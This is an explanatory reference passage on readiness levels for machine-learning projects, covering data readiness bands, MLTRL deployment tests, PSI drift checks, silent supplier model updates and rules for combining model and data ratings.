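Lawrence first set out the scale in a January 2017 blog post, *Data Readiness Levels*. He expected many datasets to drop back to B1 whenever their use changed, no matter how many times they had reached A1 before. But the work up to B1 can be reused. In one of his imagined conversations, bringing a dataset to B1 costs $100,000 and four further studies need the same data, so the cost comes to $20,000 per study. If all five teams started from the raw records, they would spend $500,000 in total.

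This saving depends on separating general work from work for a particular task. Lawrence now teaches the bands as three activities: access (band C), assess (band B) and address (band A). "Assess" includes only what analysts can do without a question in mind. He concedes that the separation is imperfect. For example, analysts often decide how to fill in missing values while they assess a dataset, and their choice may suit one later use but be wrong for another.

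His second case study shows how a mistake in band B can hide a pattern in the data. Researchers in Uganda were studying whether malaria rates in neighbouring districts rose and fell together. For privacy reasons, they received only totals for each area, and one of them finished his doctoral thesis without finding the expected pattern. The researchers later worked with the United Nations, which had permission to see the records of individual health centres. They discovered that the totals had been added up without allowing for missing figures, so a district where half of the clinics sent no report would look healthier than it was. The pattern appeared once they changed their model to handle the missing values.

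Lawrence believes the levels would have prompted the team to question the totals earlier. This is plausible, since his band B checks include how whoever combined the data handled missing values. But he was writing with hindsight, and he calls both case studies anecdotal. He also doubts the people who supplied the totals could have answered the question.

### Fifteen questions for language projects

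*We Need to Talk About Data* (Olsson and Sahlgren, 2021) turns the bands into a questionnaire for projects that process text. It has five questions on access, two on validity and eight on usefulness. These include whether the team has lawful access to the data, whether it knows the data's characteristics, and whether the stakeholders agree on the objective. The possible answers are "yes", "partially", "no" and "don't know", which counts as the worst. The team answers together at the start of the project and again before its first experiments.

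Nine brief examples from the authors' own projects, three for each band, show why such questions are useful:

- A project counted on a public news archive that turned out to be a commercial feed, and its licence prevented the team from publishing the dataset.
- Staff at one organisation ignored their managers' request to release data. Olsson and Sahlgren add that fear for jobs can have this effect.
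- People who had labelled the same texts disagreed so often that the labelling had to start again.
- One client supplied excellent unlabelled text, but nobody had planned for labelling, so the team had to use a method that needed no labels.

Olsson and Sahlgren say the questionnaire has been very useful in several projects, but they don't compare those projects with others. They deliberately keep the details vague to protect the clients, so outsiders can't check them. The one case they follow through two rounds of questions is fictitious.

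In that case, the project goes ahead with its experiments even though the licences, legal access and ethics review are still incomplete at the second round. Under Lawrence's definitions, the data would not yet have reached C1. Olsson and Sahlgren accept this for experiments as long as someone completes the missing work before the results go into general use. Their method therefore produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, and a team can work on all three bands at once.

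They also define band B slightly differently, requiring valid data to be representative of the task at hand, whereas Lawrence does not consider the task until band A. Under their definition, the airline could not finish band B before deciding to study pumps, and a later team with a different question would have to repeat part of the work.

The team plots its answers on a radar chart, a wheel with one spoke per question. "Don't know" is at the centre and "yes" near the rim, and the aim is for the shape that joins the answers to cover as much area as possible. The area is a poor measure, though, because it depends on the order of the questions. On a chart with 15 equally spaced spokes, it is proportional to

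r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r₁₅r₁

where each r is the distance of an answer from the centre. Suppose that a team answers "yes" to seven questions and "don't know" to the other eight. If the seven are next to each other, six of the 15 products count, and the shape covers 40% of the maximum area. If no two of them are neighbours, every product is zero and so is the area. The individual answers are a safer guide than the size of the shape.

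### Levels of processing

Other scales with similar names mostly record how much work people have done on the data. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Brewer, Widener and colleagues (2025), in *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale*, proposed five levels for the huge datasets that train scientific models. They interviewed the laboratory's scientists and studied typical workflows in climate science, nuclear fusion, health and materials science. Their matrix sets the levels against five stages of processing, and each level brings in one more stage:

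| Level | New stage | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw | Ingest | First collection of the data |
| 2. Cleaned | Preprocess | Standard formats, first alignment in space and time |
| 3. Labelled | Transform | Basic labels, first conversion to common numerical ranges or removal of personal details |
| 4. Feature-engineered | Structure | Extraction of the quantities that matter in the field, full labelling |
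| 5. Fully AI-ready | Shard | Division into training, validation and test sets, stored in pieces that many processors can read at once |

The earlier stages also have to improve at each level. At level 1 the data only has to be collected, but by level 5 collection must be fully automatic and fast. Speed matters because the datasets can be large, and one climate model that Brewer and colleagues discuss was trained on more than ten terabytes.

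A file can meet almost every requirement in this matrix and still be wrong. If the airline had misread its blank boxes, it could label, reformat and divide the repair records perfectly without anyone noticing the mistake. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explore quality and bias in depth. The order of the levels also suits some tasks better than others. A model that learns to predict tomorrow's weather from today's needs no separate labels, because the next day's record serves as the label.

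Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I*, propose similar levels for the text that trains language models. L0 is raw material, such as the more than 30 billion web pages in the public archive Common Crawl. At L1, simple rules have removed advertisements and duplicates. Models select the most informative text for L2, and rewrite it or generate new text for L3. L4 is checked facts, organised in a database or similar form for a model to look up. In tests on web pages, mathematics and code, models trained on data from higher levels, up to L3, performed better, so more processing did tend to make the data fitter for this use.

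Data readiness levels can also combine both ideas. The military criterion that Browne and Bailey call a Data Readiness Level covers representative training data and arrangements for getting new data. According to *RAIL* (2026), Eljasik-Swoboda and co-authors rate data on existence, format and quality, legality, and expert knowledge.

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, sorts its data into four categories by who can safely rely on them (*Environmental Data Readiness Categories*, 2022). *Experimental* data are for the specialists who work on them, and unlabelled data count as experimental by default. *Analysis ready* data are available to others but unvalidated. *Decision ready* data have passed validation, and experts outside the group that produced them can use them for decisions. *Application ready* data come with a warranty, documentation and support staff, because their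 users may know little about the weather. The Met Office warns that even validated data may not be valid for a particular use, so users still have to judge whether the data suit their question.

### When more processing makes data worse

Processing a dataset can make it less fit for some uses. Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science*, point out that filling gaps helps some models, but a team developing a gap-filling method needs to know where the original gaps were. In one of their own projects, a weather-forecasting model needed almost complete data for the whole globe, because filling gaps on that scale would have taken too many resources. In another, a model learned to detect faulty readings from soil sensors and mobile-phone masts, so the irregularities were part of what it had to learn.

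If a data centre removes suspicious sensor readings and fills the gaps with estimates, its dataset moves up from "raw" to "cleaned". A forecasting team may well prefer the cleaned version, but it has no faults left for training a fault detector, so the raw version is better for that purpose. Keeping both versions, with a record of the changes, would serve both uses.

Cleaning can also introduce unintended bias. In a study of Arctic plankton that Weigel and colleagues describe, the statistical model could not use samples with missing measurements. Deleting those samples would be easy and would leave a table with no gaps, but it would bias the researchers' conclusions. Crews abandon measurements in ice and bad weather, so the deleted samples would come from the extreme conditions that reveal most about how plankton respond to their environment.

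Wang and colleagues describe how the builders of FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), removed duplicates from 96 snapshots of the web. The builders first removed duplicates across all the snapshots together, but this left a larger share of poor text from the older ones, and models trained on the result did worse. They then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which was less thorough but gave better training data.

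Weigel and colleagues think no dataset can be completely ready for every use, so they reject a single score. Instead, they list 25 criteria, mostly about what the provider has documented, and let users decide which ones matter for their project. The evidence behind the list is limited because the initial survey had only ten usable responses, and the scientists who ran the example projects judged the importance of the criteria for their own work.

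A list of 25 criteria is also harder to put in a project plan than a letter and a number. Lawrence's levels can still be useful to a manager there if each rating includes its purpose, as in "A1 for predicting pump failures", because "A1" alone could mislead anyone with a different question.

### Fit for which decision?

In his recent teaching, Lawrence connects the levels to the decisions people make with the data. *Intent, Incentives, and the Data Crisis*, his lecture notes for executives, treats the levels as "instrumentation", not as a checklist. They should help managers see when to trust a decision, when to refer it upwards and who is accountable. His slides *Uncertainty, Data Quality, and Decision Thresholds* define data quality by whether decisions are reliable enough for their consequences. In them, he advises managers to set thresholds for when a system may act alone, when it should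 only assist and when a person must take over.

This makes the purpose in band A more specific. The airline's predictions might be good enough for ordering spare pumps early, where a mistake would waste some storage space, but not for skipping a safety inspection, even though the data and the predicted failures are the same in both cases. Lawrence does not say which level a decision of a given importance requires, so managers have to set the thresholds themselves.

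### When the pretraining data are secret

Many organisations now build on a language model that another company has pretrained, and they may not be able to find out what it was trained on. In that case, the training data stay in band C, the first of Lawrence's bands. They rank above hearsay because they must have existed, but they can't reach C1 because the organisations can't load them. Nor can the organisations check for the problems in band B, such as duplicates, missing languages or unreliable sources. Wang and colleagues could sort FineWeb and other public collections into tiers because anyone can examine them. The developer of a closed model could publish its own rating, but outsiders would have to take it on trust, much as the Ugandan researchers did with the district totals.

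The buyer can still rate the data it adds. Suppose the airline wants a language model to sort mechanics' notes by type of fault. It could collect 2,000 notes, have engineers label them and bring them to A1 for testing the model. If the model sorts them well, its pretraining was evidently sufficient for notes of that kind. However, the test rates the model rather than its pretraining data, and is a poor guide to how the model will handle notes about a new type of aircraft.

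The test notes should also be new to the model. If a test has appeared on the internet, its answers may be in the model's pretraining data. The builders of FineMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages that Wang and colleagues discuss, removed known test questions for this reason. The buyer of a closed model can't check whether its developer did the same, so notes that have never left the airline are a safer test than a public benchmark.

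Finally, the buyer can rate what the developer discloses. Many of Weigel and colleagues' criteria would work for this, such as whether the developer has documented its sources, exclusions, known biases and licences. This measures openness rather than data quality, since a secretive company might have excellent data. For the pretraining data, the buyer would have to answer "don't know" to most of Olsson and Sahlgren's questions. They rank that answer below "no", which is reasonable here because a buyer who knows that a model saw no text about aircraft can supply some.

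## What happens to a level when the model or its surroundings change?

Like NASA's scale, MLTRL ends with deployment, but Lavin and colleagues treat its top level as continuing work. Regular reviews can send parts of the system back to lower levels.

### Tests around the launch

Old data can't fully show how a new version will behave in live use, so Lavin and colleagues add four kinds of test at level 8. The table gives the usual meaning of each test's name, with an example for new weights on the cloud-sorting satellite.

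| Test | Procedure | On the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | The new version receives live data, but only the old version's answers count | Both versions sort every picture, and the satellite acts on the old one's answers |
| Canary test | The new version does a small share of the real work, which grows if nothing goes wrong | The new weights decide on 5% of the pictures, then 20%, then all |
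| A/B test | The team assigns cases at random to two versions and compares a result that matters to users | Each version sorts half of the pictures, and the team compares how many clear ones reach the ground |
| Blue/green deployment | The team prepares a second copy of the system, moves all the work to it at once and keeps the old copy ready | Both sets of weights stay on board, so one command restores the old set |

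A shadow test is the safest of these, but it leaves out everything that happens after an answer, such as how users respond. A canary test includes those effects and can also expose faults unrelated to accuracy. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist from Google, describes a new model that fails to load on an older server because it needs a newer version of one software operation. A satellite with old flight software could have the same problem. Canary tests take effort, though. One Google team without suitable tools found its only attempt so painful that it said it would never run another.

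The team must also set up automatic logs before launch, which record statistics of the incoming data alongside the model's performance.

### When the right answers arrive late

At level 9, the team monitors data quality, data drift and concept drift. A data-quality fault might be a supplier changing its file format without notice. Lavin and colleagues want the team to write the drift tests well before deployment. How often the level 9 review happens depends on the system and its field.

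The most direct check is to compare the model's answers with the right ones, but the right answers often come late. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from banking. A bank takes on 100 customers whose predicted risk of defaulting within the next year averages 5%. It expects five defaults, but has to wait 12 months to count them. In such cases, Lavin and colleagues tell teams to store the model's outputs to score later.

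The satellite has a worse problem because it discards the pictures it labels cloudy, so nobody finds out which of them were clear. Its team would have to transmit a random sample of all pictures, including rejected ones, and have people label them. Breck and colleagues recommend this kind of regular hand-labelling. A sample of 400 pictures would measure an accuracy of about 95% to within roughly two percentage points, so it would reveal a large drop in accuracy quickly but could miss a small one.

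### A drift check with numbers

Teams that lack up-to-date answers often watch the inputs. A common measure, especially in banking, is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how two sets of data fall into the same bins:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Both factors always have the same sign, so every change adds to the total. In this invented example, the satellite's team sorts pictures by brightness, and winter snow has made more of them bright. The last two columns show two possible patterns in the classifier's accuracy.

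| Brightness | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI | Accuracy if snow is hard | Accuracy if dark pictures are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 25% | 15% | 0.051 | 98% | 90% |
| Fairly dark | 25% | 20% | 0.011 | 98% | 96% |
| Fairly bright | 25% | 25% | 0 | 96% | 98% |
| Bright | 25% | 40% | 0.071 | 90% | 98% |

The PSI is 0.133. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a significant change that needs action. The team therefore has a moderate change to investigate.

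The PSI doesn't measure whether the classifier has become worse. The classifier's accuracy on the old pictures was 95.5% under either pattern. If its accuracy within each bin stays the same, the new mix lowers overall accuracy to 94.3% when snow is hard, but raises it to 96.4% when dark pictures are hard. Concept drift can also reduce accuracy without affecting the PSI. Suppose 5% of the pictures show thin haze, which the classifier calls cloudy, and the owners decide that haze now counts as clear. Accuracy falls by five percentage points, but the brightness of the pictures hasn't changed, so the PSI for this change is zero.

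The PSI also depends on the choice of bins. If the team merged the two darker bins into one and the two brighter bins into another, the same pictures would give a PSI of 0.093, which counts as little change.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that the limits of 0.10 and 0.25 have no statistical justification. A better test takes account of the number of bins and the sizes of the two samples, n and m. It multiplies the PSI by

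n × m ÷ (n + m)

and compares the result with a limit that chance alone would exceed in only 5% of checks. For four bins, the limit is about 7.8. With 100 pictures in each sample, the satellite's result is about 6.6, so the change might be chance. With 5,000 in each, it is about 330, so the mix of pictures has almost certainly changed.

Large samples create the opposite difficulty, because even a small shift can exceed the limit. With 5,000 pictures in each sample, a PSI of just over 0.003 would do so. In Ba's own example, the share of a bank chatbot's users who ask for their balance rises from 25% to 33% in a week. The PSI is only 0.036, but the test result is 90.5 against a limit of 9.5. Ba concludes that the usual PSI bands are misleading because they would trigger no action. However, the test shows only that the mix of questions has changed, and the chatbot may answer them as well as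 before.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If nothing changes, a team that runs an independent test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Harbormaster* (2026) describes a system for detecting anomalies at sea that keeps the rule-of-thumb limits but adds a second test. The system flags drift at a PSI of 0.25, or at 0.10 if the second test also finds a change.

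### Does drift usually do harm?

Evidence from real systems also suggests that teams should not treat input drift as a measure of lost accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the correlation between the two as weak. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector showed no statistically significant loss of performance in later periods, although its inputs had drifted. This result doesn't rule out a small loss, but it shows that inputs can drift without severely degrading a model's performance.

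Researchers have therefore looked for alarms that respond only to harmful drift. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents one for models that make predictions from tables. The alarm briefly retrains a copy of the model's final part to keep giving correct answers on a small labelled set while changing its answers on a new, unlabelled batch. If the new batch resembles familiar data, these two goals conflict and the retrained model does worse on the labelled set. If the batch is unfamiliar in a way that makes the model's predictions uncertain, the goals conflict less, which sets off the alarm.

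On 14 datasets, the method struck a better balance between catching harmful changes and ignoring harmless ones than competing methods did. However, its proof covers only extreme changes, and the proof's main condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. A team could use the method to decide when to label more data, but would still need the labels to learn how much accuracy the model had lost.

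### Three ways back down

A team that finds a real problem may have to return part of the system to a lower level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. The component must then meet that level's requirements again and pass its review. They distinguish three kinds:

- A discovery switchback follows when the team finds a technical gap. For example, a vision algorithm at level 6 works only with a class of camera that the product may not have, so it returns to level 3 for tests with a cheaper one.
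- A review switchback is a decision by a review panel, often because money or priorities have changed. Panels commonly send work from level 6 or 7 to level 4. They also return it from level 8 to level 7 when they notice missing tests.
- An embedded switchback is a return that the process itself prescribes. One takes a proof of concept from level 4 to level 2 for further research, and another applies to systems already in use.

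In Lavin and colleagues' definition of level 9, any change to a component of the deployed version triggers a switchback to level 7 or earlier. Elsewhere they describe the switchback as going from level 9 to level 4. The two descriptions are consistent if small improvements go back to level 7, which concerns integration, and new features go back further.

MLTRL doesn't specify whether new weights count as a changed component when the code stays the same. They probably should, since the weights determine the answers and MLTRL gives each model its own version number. On this reading, the satellite's team can't treat a retrained classifier as a small fix, as it could under TRL. The old weights can stay in service while the new ones go through levels 7 and 8, so giving each version its own level is clearest.

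### What weekly retraining would cost

If the satellite's team retrained every week, it would need 104 gated reviews a year, half at level 7 and half at level 8. Looking back for a day or two after each graduation would take two to four days of every working week. A week-long shadow test would end just as the next model arrived. A real team would probably treat the reviews as a formality or retrain less often.

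The team should first find out whether it needs a new model every week. Breck and colleagues suggest running older models beside the current one in a small A/B test to measure how quality declines as a model ages. If a month-old classifier is nearly as good as a new one, the team can retrain monthly and avoid about three-quarters of the reviews.

If the model goes out of date within days, a program can check each new version and block it if it fails. In the sample limits Breck and colleagues give, the error on an important slice of the data must stay below 5% and must change by less than one percentage point from the previous release. The team needs both limits because a classifier whose error on snow pictures rose by 0.9 points with each weekly release would pass the second test every time, but would be nine points worse after ten weeks.

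The review panel could then approve the retraining procedure and its automatic checks once, and meet again when a version failed, a data source changed or the regular level 9 review was due. Lavin and colleagues let organisations adapt the process to their resources, so this seems a reasonable compromise. But it weakens the rule, because nobody would examine most of the versions, and automatic checks find only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to test for.

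### A score for the testing itself

The rubric of Breck and colleagues, the scorecard for the level 7 review, can be used to rate such procedures. It has 28 tests in four groups of seven. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the results, or a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so it is at most seven.

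| Group | One of its seven tests | Points in an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Written rules for what plausible inputs look like | 5 |
| Model development | Good enough results on every important slice of the data | 4.5 |
| Infrastructure | Quick and safe return to an earlier model | 4 |
| Monitoring | Notice of changes in the systems that supply data | 1 |

This team's final score is 1, in the band for systems that may have "serious holes in reliability". The average of its totals is about 3.6, which would fall in the 3 to 5 band that Breck and colleagues consider suitable for mission-critical systems. Because the final score is the lowest total, good work on data can't hide poor monitoring. Within a group, though, all tests count equally, so a team can make up for a missing important test with an easier one.

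The rubric suits frequent retraining because it mostly rates how a team tests its models. The score stays the same from one version to the next if the automatic tests keep running, while the team has to earn an MLTRL level again. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that the current model is good.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. Comparing inputs in training with those in live use was perhaps the most important test, but it was also one of the least common. The interviews also helped teams directly. One realised that it could not tell if its worldwide service made poor predictions in a single country. Breck and colleagues report that the score bands agreed with other impressions of Google's systems, but they do not report whether high-scoring systems failed less often.

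### Borrowed models

All this assumes that the team decides when its model changes, which may not be true if the model comes from another company. An off-the-shelf model that enters MLTRL at level 3, or at level 4 like the recycling app's image recogniser, must still pass every later level with the buyer's data and uses in mind. The Unified AI Readiness Level, a 2026 scale, has a similar rule that maturity is not inherited.

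Lavin and colleagues rule out a switchback to a level that the project never completed, since the team may lack the skills for it. Under this rule, a buyer who starts partway up the levels with a borrowed model can't return it to level 2 for research if it has a basic flaw, but can add checks around it or choose another model.

These rules work reasonably well for a model whose weights the buyer has downloaded, because the files stay the same until the buyer replaces them, but less well for a general-purpose language model used over a network. The airline from the previous section, which wanted a language model to sort mechanics' notes, can write clean code around the model at level 3, try it on real notes at level 4, build a golden dataset at level 7 and run a shadow test at level 8. At level 9, any change to a component should send the system back to level 7, but the supplier can change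 the model without the airline's knowledge. If that happened, the airline would still list the system at level 9, although nobody had tested the model it was now using.

### How often do suppliers change their models?

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and services of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered names with dates or version numbers, but only five documented a way to request one fixed version. Other names are aliases, which the supplier can point to a newer model at any time. For example, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in use for 19 months while changing the model behind it across ten releases.

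A fixed version name doesn't guarantee that the system is unchanged, because the supplier may change the hidden instructions, safety filters or routing around the model. None of the nine companies scored gave outsiders a way to verify that the system in service was the one in its published safety tests. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in the models themselves. They sent the letter "x" to a model and asked for a single token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many of them. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. At one OpenAI model's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year.

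The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. This averages about one per service every 14 months, but the changes were spread very unevenly, and the researchers found none in OpenAI's 19 services. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, but customers who use such a model through a hosting company still depend on how the company runs it. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

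A buyer may not be able to use the method, because only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. Like a drift alarm, the method shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the answers are worse.

### Requalifying a model that someone else controls

The airline could combine these methods. It would request a fixed version where possible and run a cheap check for changes every hour. If the check raised an alarm or the supplier announced an update, the component would return to level 7 and the airline would run its golden dataset again. Before launch, the airline should measure how much the component's score normally varies, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. It should also add new notes to the dataset from time to time, because every run sends the old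 ones to the supplier, which might use them in training if the contract allows it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that the required response depend on the change. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a gradual drift in behaviour would require new documentation, and a change to a surrounding component such as a filter would require public notice. Their numerical limits are illustrations, and they warn that suppliers might tune their models to a known set of test questions. The proposal is for regulators and suppliers, but a buyer could ask for similar terms in a contract.

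If the new version fails, the airline can return to the old one only while somebody still offers it. Cohere withdrew one of its models from its own service in September 2025, while Amazon continued to offer it until August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall also found one host, Replicate, that identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents and keeps older versions available. A buyer there can check that it is getting exactly the model it tested. With other hosts, the airline needs a second model that has already passed its own level 8 review, or enough staff to sort the notes by hand.

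## How are model readiness and data readiness combined into one judgement?

Suppose the airline rates its pump-failure model at MLTRL 7 and its repair records at B2. It can't compare the two ratings directly, because one scale has only numbers, the other adds letters, and their numbers run in opposite directions. The first rating also describes a component of a project, while the second describes a dataset. To reach one judgement, the airline has to translate one scale into the other and then choose a rule for combining the ratings.

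### Matching bands to levels

The MLTRL definitions mention "data readiness" but not Lawrence's bands, so the pairing of the two scales in this table is this reference's own interpretation. The last column gives the state the data must reach before the project can pass the review at the end of each level.

| MLTRL level | Data requirement | Data Readiness Level it seems to presuppose |
|---|---|---|
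| 0 | A view on how to get the data | C4 |
| 1 | A small sample, real or synthetic | C1 for the sample, C4 for the full dataset |
| 2 | Benchmarks or simulated data that expose the model's limits | A1 for the research question, though the project's own data can still be in band C |
| 3 | The same, plus fixed test sets and mock data | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Real, representative data from the intended use | A1 for the demonstration |
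| 5 | The same data, shared with more engineers | A1 for the demonstration, with access settled for the new users |
| 6 | Extra sources, altered inputs, legal compliance | A1 for the product, after a check of each new source from band C upwards |
| 7 | Golden dataset, tests for faults in the pipeline | A1 for testing the model inside the larger system |
| 8 | Automatic logs of incoming data | A1 for the expected conditions of use |
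| 9 | Continuous logs, attention to new rules on data | A1 at the latest check |

Model readiness can rise before data readiness does. Up to MLTRL level 3, a project can use samples, benchmarks and simulations while its own data remain hearsay (C4). At level 4, the real data have to move from C4 to A1. A manager who tracks only the MLTRL level would see the project pass four reviews and then stall. This kind of overrun led Lawrence to propose his data readiness levels.

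The airline can also use the table to convert a band into a level. A project whose real data are still in band B can't pass the level 4 review, so its data are at level 4 at best.

### The minimum rule

Lavin and colleagues give a system the level of its least ready part. For a system with three parts, this minimum rule is:

system level = min(model level, interface level, data level)

Suppose the airline's model is at level 7, and the interface that sends its warnings to the maintenance planners is at level 6. The airline then takes over a smaller company and wants the system to cover both fleets. The smaller company's records are in band B, because their blank "fault" boxes are still ambiguous. The data are therefore at level 4:

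min(7, 6, 4) = 4

The airline has no sound evidence yet that the system works on the new fleet, even though the three levels average about 5.7, which suggests a system comfortably past its proof of concept.

An average also depends on the numbers assigned to the levels, and any other numbering that keeps their order is just as legitimate. The next table compares the airline's system with a rival whose parts are at levels 6, 6 and 5. It uses the original numbers, then the curve that Conrow fitted to NASA's scale, then a numbering that counts the step from 4 to 5 double (so level 4 becomes 3).

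| Numbering | Airline (7, 6, 4) | Rival (6, 6, 5) | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 5.67 | Neither |
| Conrow's curve | 2.84 | 2.57 | Airline |
| Double step from 4 to 5 | 5.33 | 5.67 | Rival |

The average can put either system ahead depending on the numbering, even though the systems are unchanged. The minimum rule puts the rival ahead under all three numberings.

*RAIL* combines the parts of a rating by taking the minimum, but still averages levels across ten graduate theses that a language model had rated. The average was 4.7 under the original TRL definitions and 6.2 under a version adapted to AI. A count shows the same shift without assuming that the steps between levels are equal. Nine of the ten theses got a higher level under the adapted version, and the other got the same level.

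The minimum rule assumes that level 4 for data is comparable to level 4 for a model, so the reliability of its result depends on how well the two scales match. If the airline decided that band B data should count as level 5, the whole system would move up to 5.

### Objections to the minimum

If a system's level is the minimum of its components' levels, a team can work for a year without raising it. Suppose the airline's programmers raise the interface from 6 to 8 while the data stay at 4. The system also stays at 4, and their managers may conclude that nothing has happened. The minimum can reasonably guide a decision about deployment, since the better interface hasn't made the system any more usable on the new fleet, but it doesn't measure the programmers' work.

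One harsh rating can also decide the result. Suppose that six parts all deserve a 6, and that an assessor has a 10% chance of rating each of them one level too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system comes out at 5 is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

With three parts it would be 27%. One generous rating can't make up for a harsh one, so a detailed scheme will tend to give lower results than a coarse one for the same system. Correcting this takes fairly little work, since a second assessor needs to check only the lowest ratings. The first assessor should also have to give evidence for those ratings. *RAIL*, for instance, lets a weakness cap the overall level only if the assessor can quote the passage that shows it.

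Rating a system too low is often safer than rating it too high, so some people would accept errors on the harsh side, but delay can also do harm. If the airline's system could predict failures on the new fleet, some pumps would fail without warning every month it stayed at level 4.

The rule should also cover only the parts a system needs. If an optional chart of past failures is at level 3, the airline can remove it and keep the rest. *RAIL* restricts the minimum to "essential" parts for this reason. However, a team under pressure may be tempted to call its weakest part optional.

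The minimum can also overstate a system's readiness. A model that takes a pump's age in flying hours and a database that records it in flights may each work perfectly, but together they will give nonsense. Rating the interface as a separate part helps catch such faults, but the minimum is still best treated as an upper limit on the system's level until someone has tested the parts together.

### Reporting the whole profile

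The airline could avoid the problem by reporting every rating: 7 for the model, 6 for the interface and 4 for the data. This takes one line and shows a manager where to send more people. The STAR levels, a proposal for autonomous spacecraft, similarly keep autonomy and human trust on separate axes.

But profiles can't always rank projects. The airline's system has the better model and its rival has the better data, so neither is ahead on every part. A committee with 40 projects to fund will want something simpler, and if it gets only profiles, someone will probably average them.

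A sensible compromise is to give the lowest rating and its cause, followed by the other ratings, as in "level 4, limited by the new fleet's repair records; model 7, interface 6". The reader gets a cautious answer and can see that the limit comes from one dataset, which analysts might be able to fix in a few weeks.

### Six dimensions in a software tool

A proposal from 2019 combined the ratings of a whole project in this way. Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer, in *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning based Innovations*, extended the READINESSnavigator, a program that helps innovators and investors judge new products. The original program rated how ready a company was to manufacture its product, which means little for software that learns from data. They replaced that rating with six others, four of them about data:

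| Dimension | Levels | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 6 | A vague idea of using AI | A complete specification |
| Algorithm | 8 | No known method for the problem | A method in production |
| Data existence | 9 | No data and no known way to gather them | Data and a working process for gathering more |
| Data format and quality | 5 | A format that nobody understands yet | Data of high quality |
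| Data legality | 8 | Unclear whether the use is legal | A supreme court ruling that allows it |
| Expert knowledge | 7 | No identified field of knowledge | Good knowledge in machine-readable form |

The overall level is the lowest of all the program's ratings, including model readiness, data readiness and customer demand. Users can skip a dimension that doesn't apply. This is reasonable when, for example, a project needs no expert knowledge, but it also lets a team leave out an embarrassing rating.

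Some levels depend on levels in other dimensions. A project can't go above level 4 for its algorithm without real data of good quality, because the next step is to evaluate the algorithm on such data. At level 6 the team tunes the algorithm's settings, and Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues warn that tuning on inaccurate data may only fit the algorithm to the errors. These dependencies prevent a team from claiming a high level for its algorithm without suitable data, whereas taking the minimum level would only keep that claim from raising the overall result.

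The different lengths of the scales cause trouble. Taken literally, the minimum rule would keep every project that rates data quality at 5 or below, since that scale has no higher level. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues recognise that the levels need converting to a common range, but their program could not yet do this and they adjusted levels by hand. They give no formula. Two obvious candidates for converting to a nine-level scale are

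9 × level ÷ number of levels

and

1 + 8 × (level − 1) ÷ (number of levels − 1)

The second makes the lowest level of every scale equal to 1. For a project at level 2 of 5 for data quality and level 3 of 8 for legality, they disagree about which is the weakness:

| Formula | Data quality | Legality | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 | 3.4 | Legality |
| Second | 3.0 | 3.3 | Data quality |

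The team would go to a lawyer under one formula and a data analyst under the other. Both formulas wrongly treat the steps within a scale as equal, as averaging does. Matching levels by what they require, as in the table of bands above, takes more judgement but avoids this mistake.

The top level for legality is also odd. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues say that a company need not take a case through every court before launching a product. But under the minimum rule, almost no project could reach the top of the overall scale, however good its data and software were.

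The six dimensions were tried on 25 ideas for AI products at a mainly technical company. The company's technical ratings were typically higher than its ratings for legality, patents and market demand, which would have required outside help. In the project closest to launch, the team found during the first assessment that nobody had defined exactly what the system should learn, and fixed this before it started building.

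This was useful to catch, but the company had not fully developed and marketed any of the 25 ideas, and there was no control group. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues accept that they could not yet reliably prove a benefit. They also cite an earlier study in which start-ups that used the tool's underlying method succeeded significantly more often than others. That study was done before the AI dimensions were added, so it can't show whether those dimensions help.

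### Readiness against generality

All these ratings depend on agreement about what the system is supposed to do. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, argue that a readiness level for an AI technology means little until someone specifies how general the technology has to be. They charted 12 technologies, with generality on the horizontal axis and TRL on the vertical. On most charts, each level of generality includes the levels below it and adds harder tasks or conditions.

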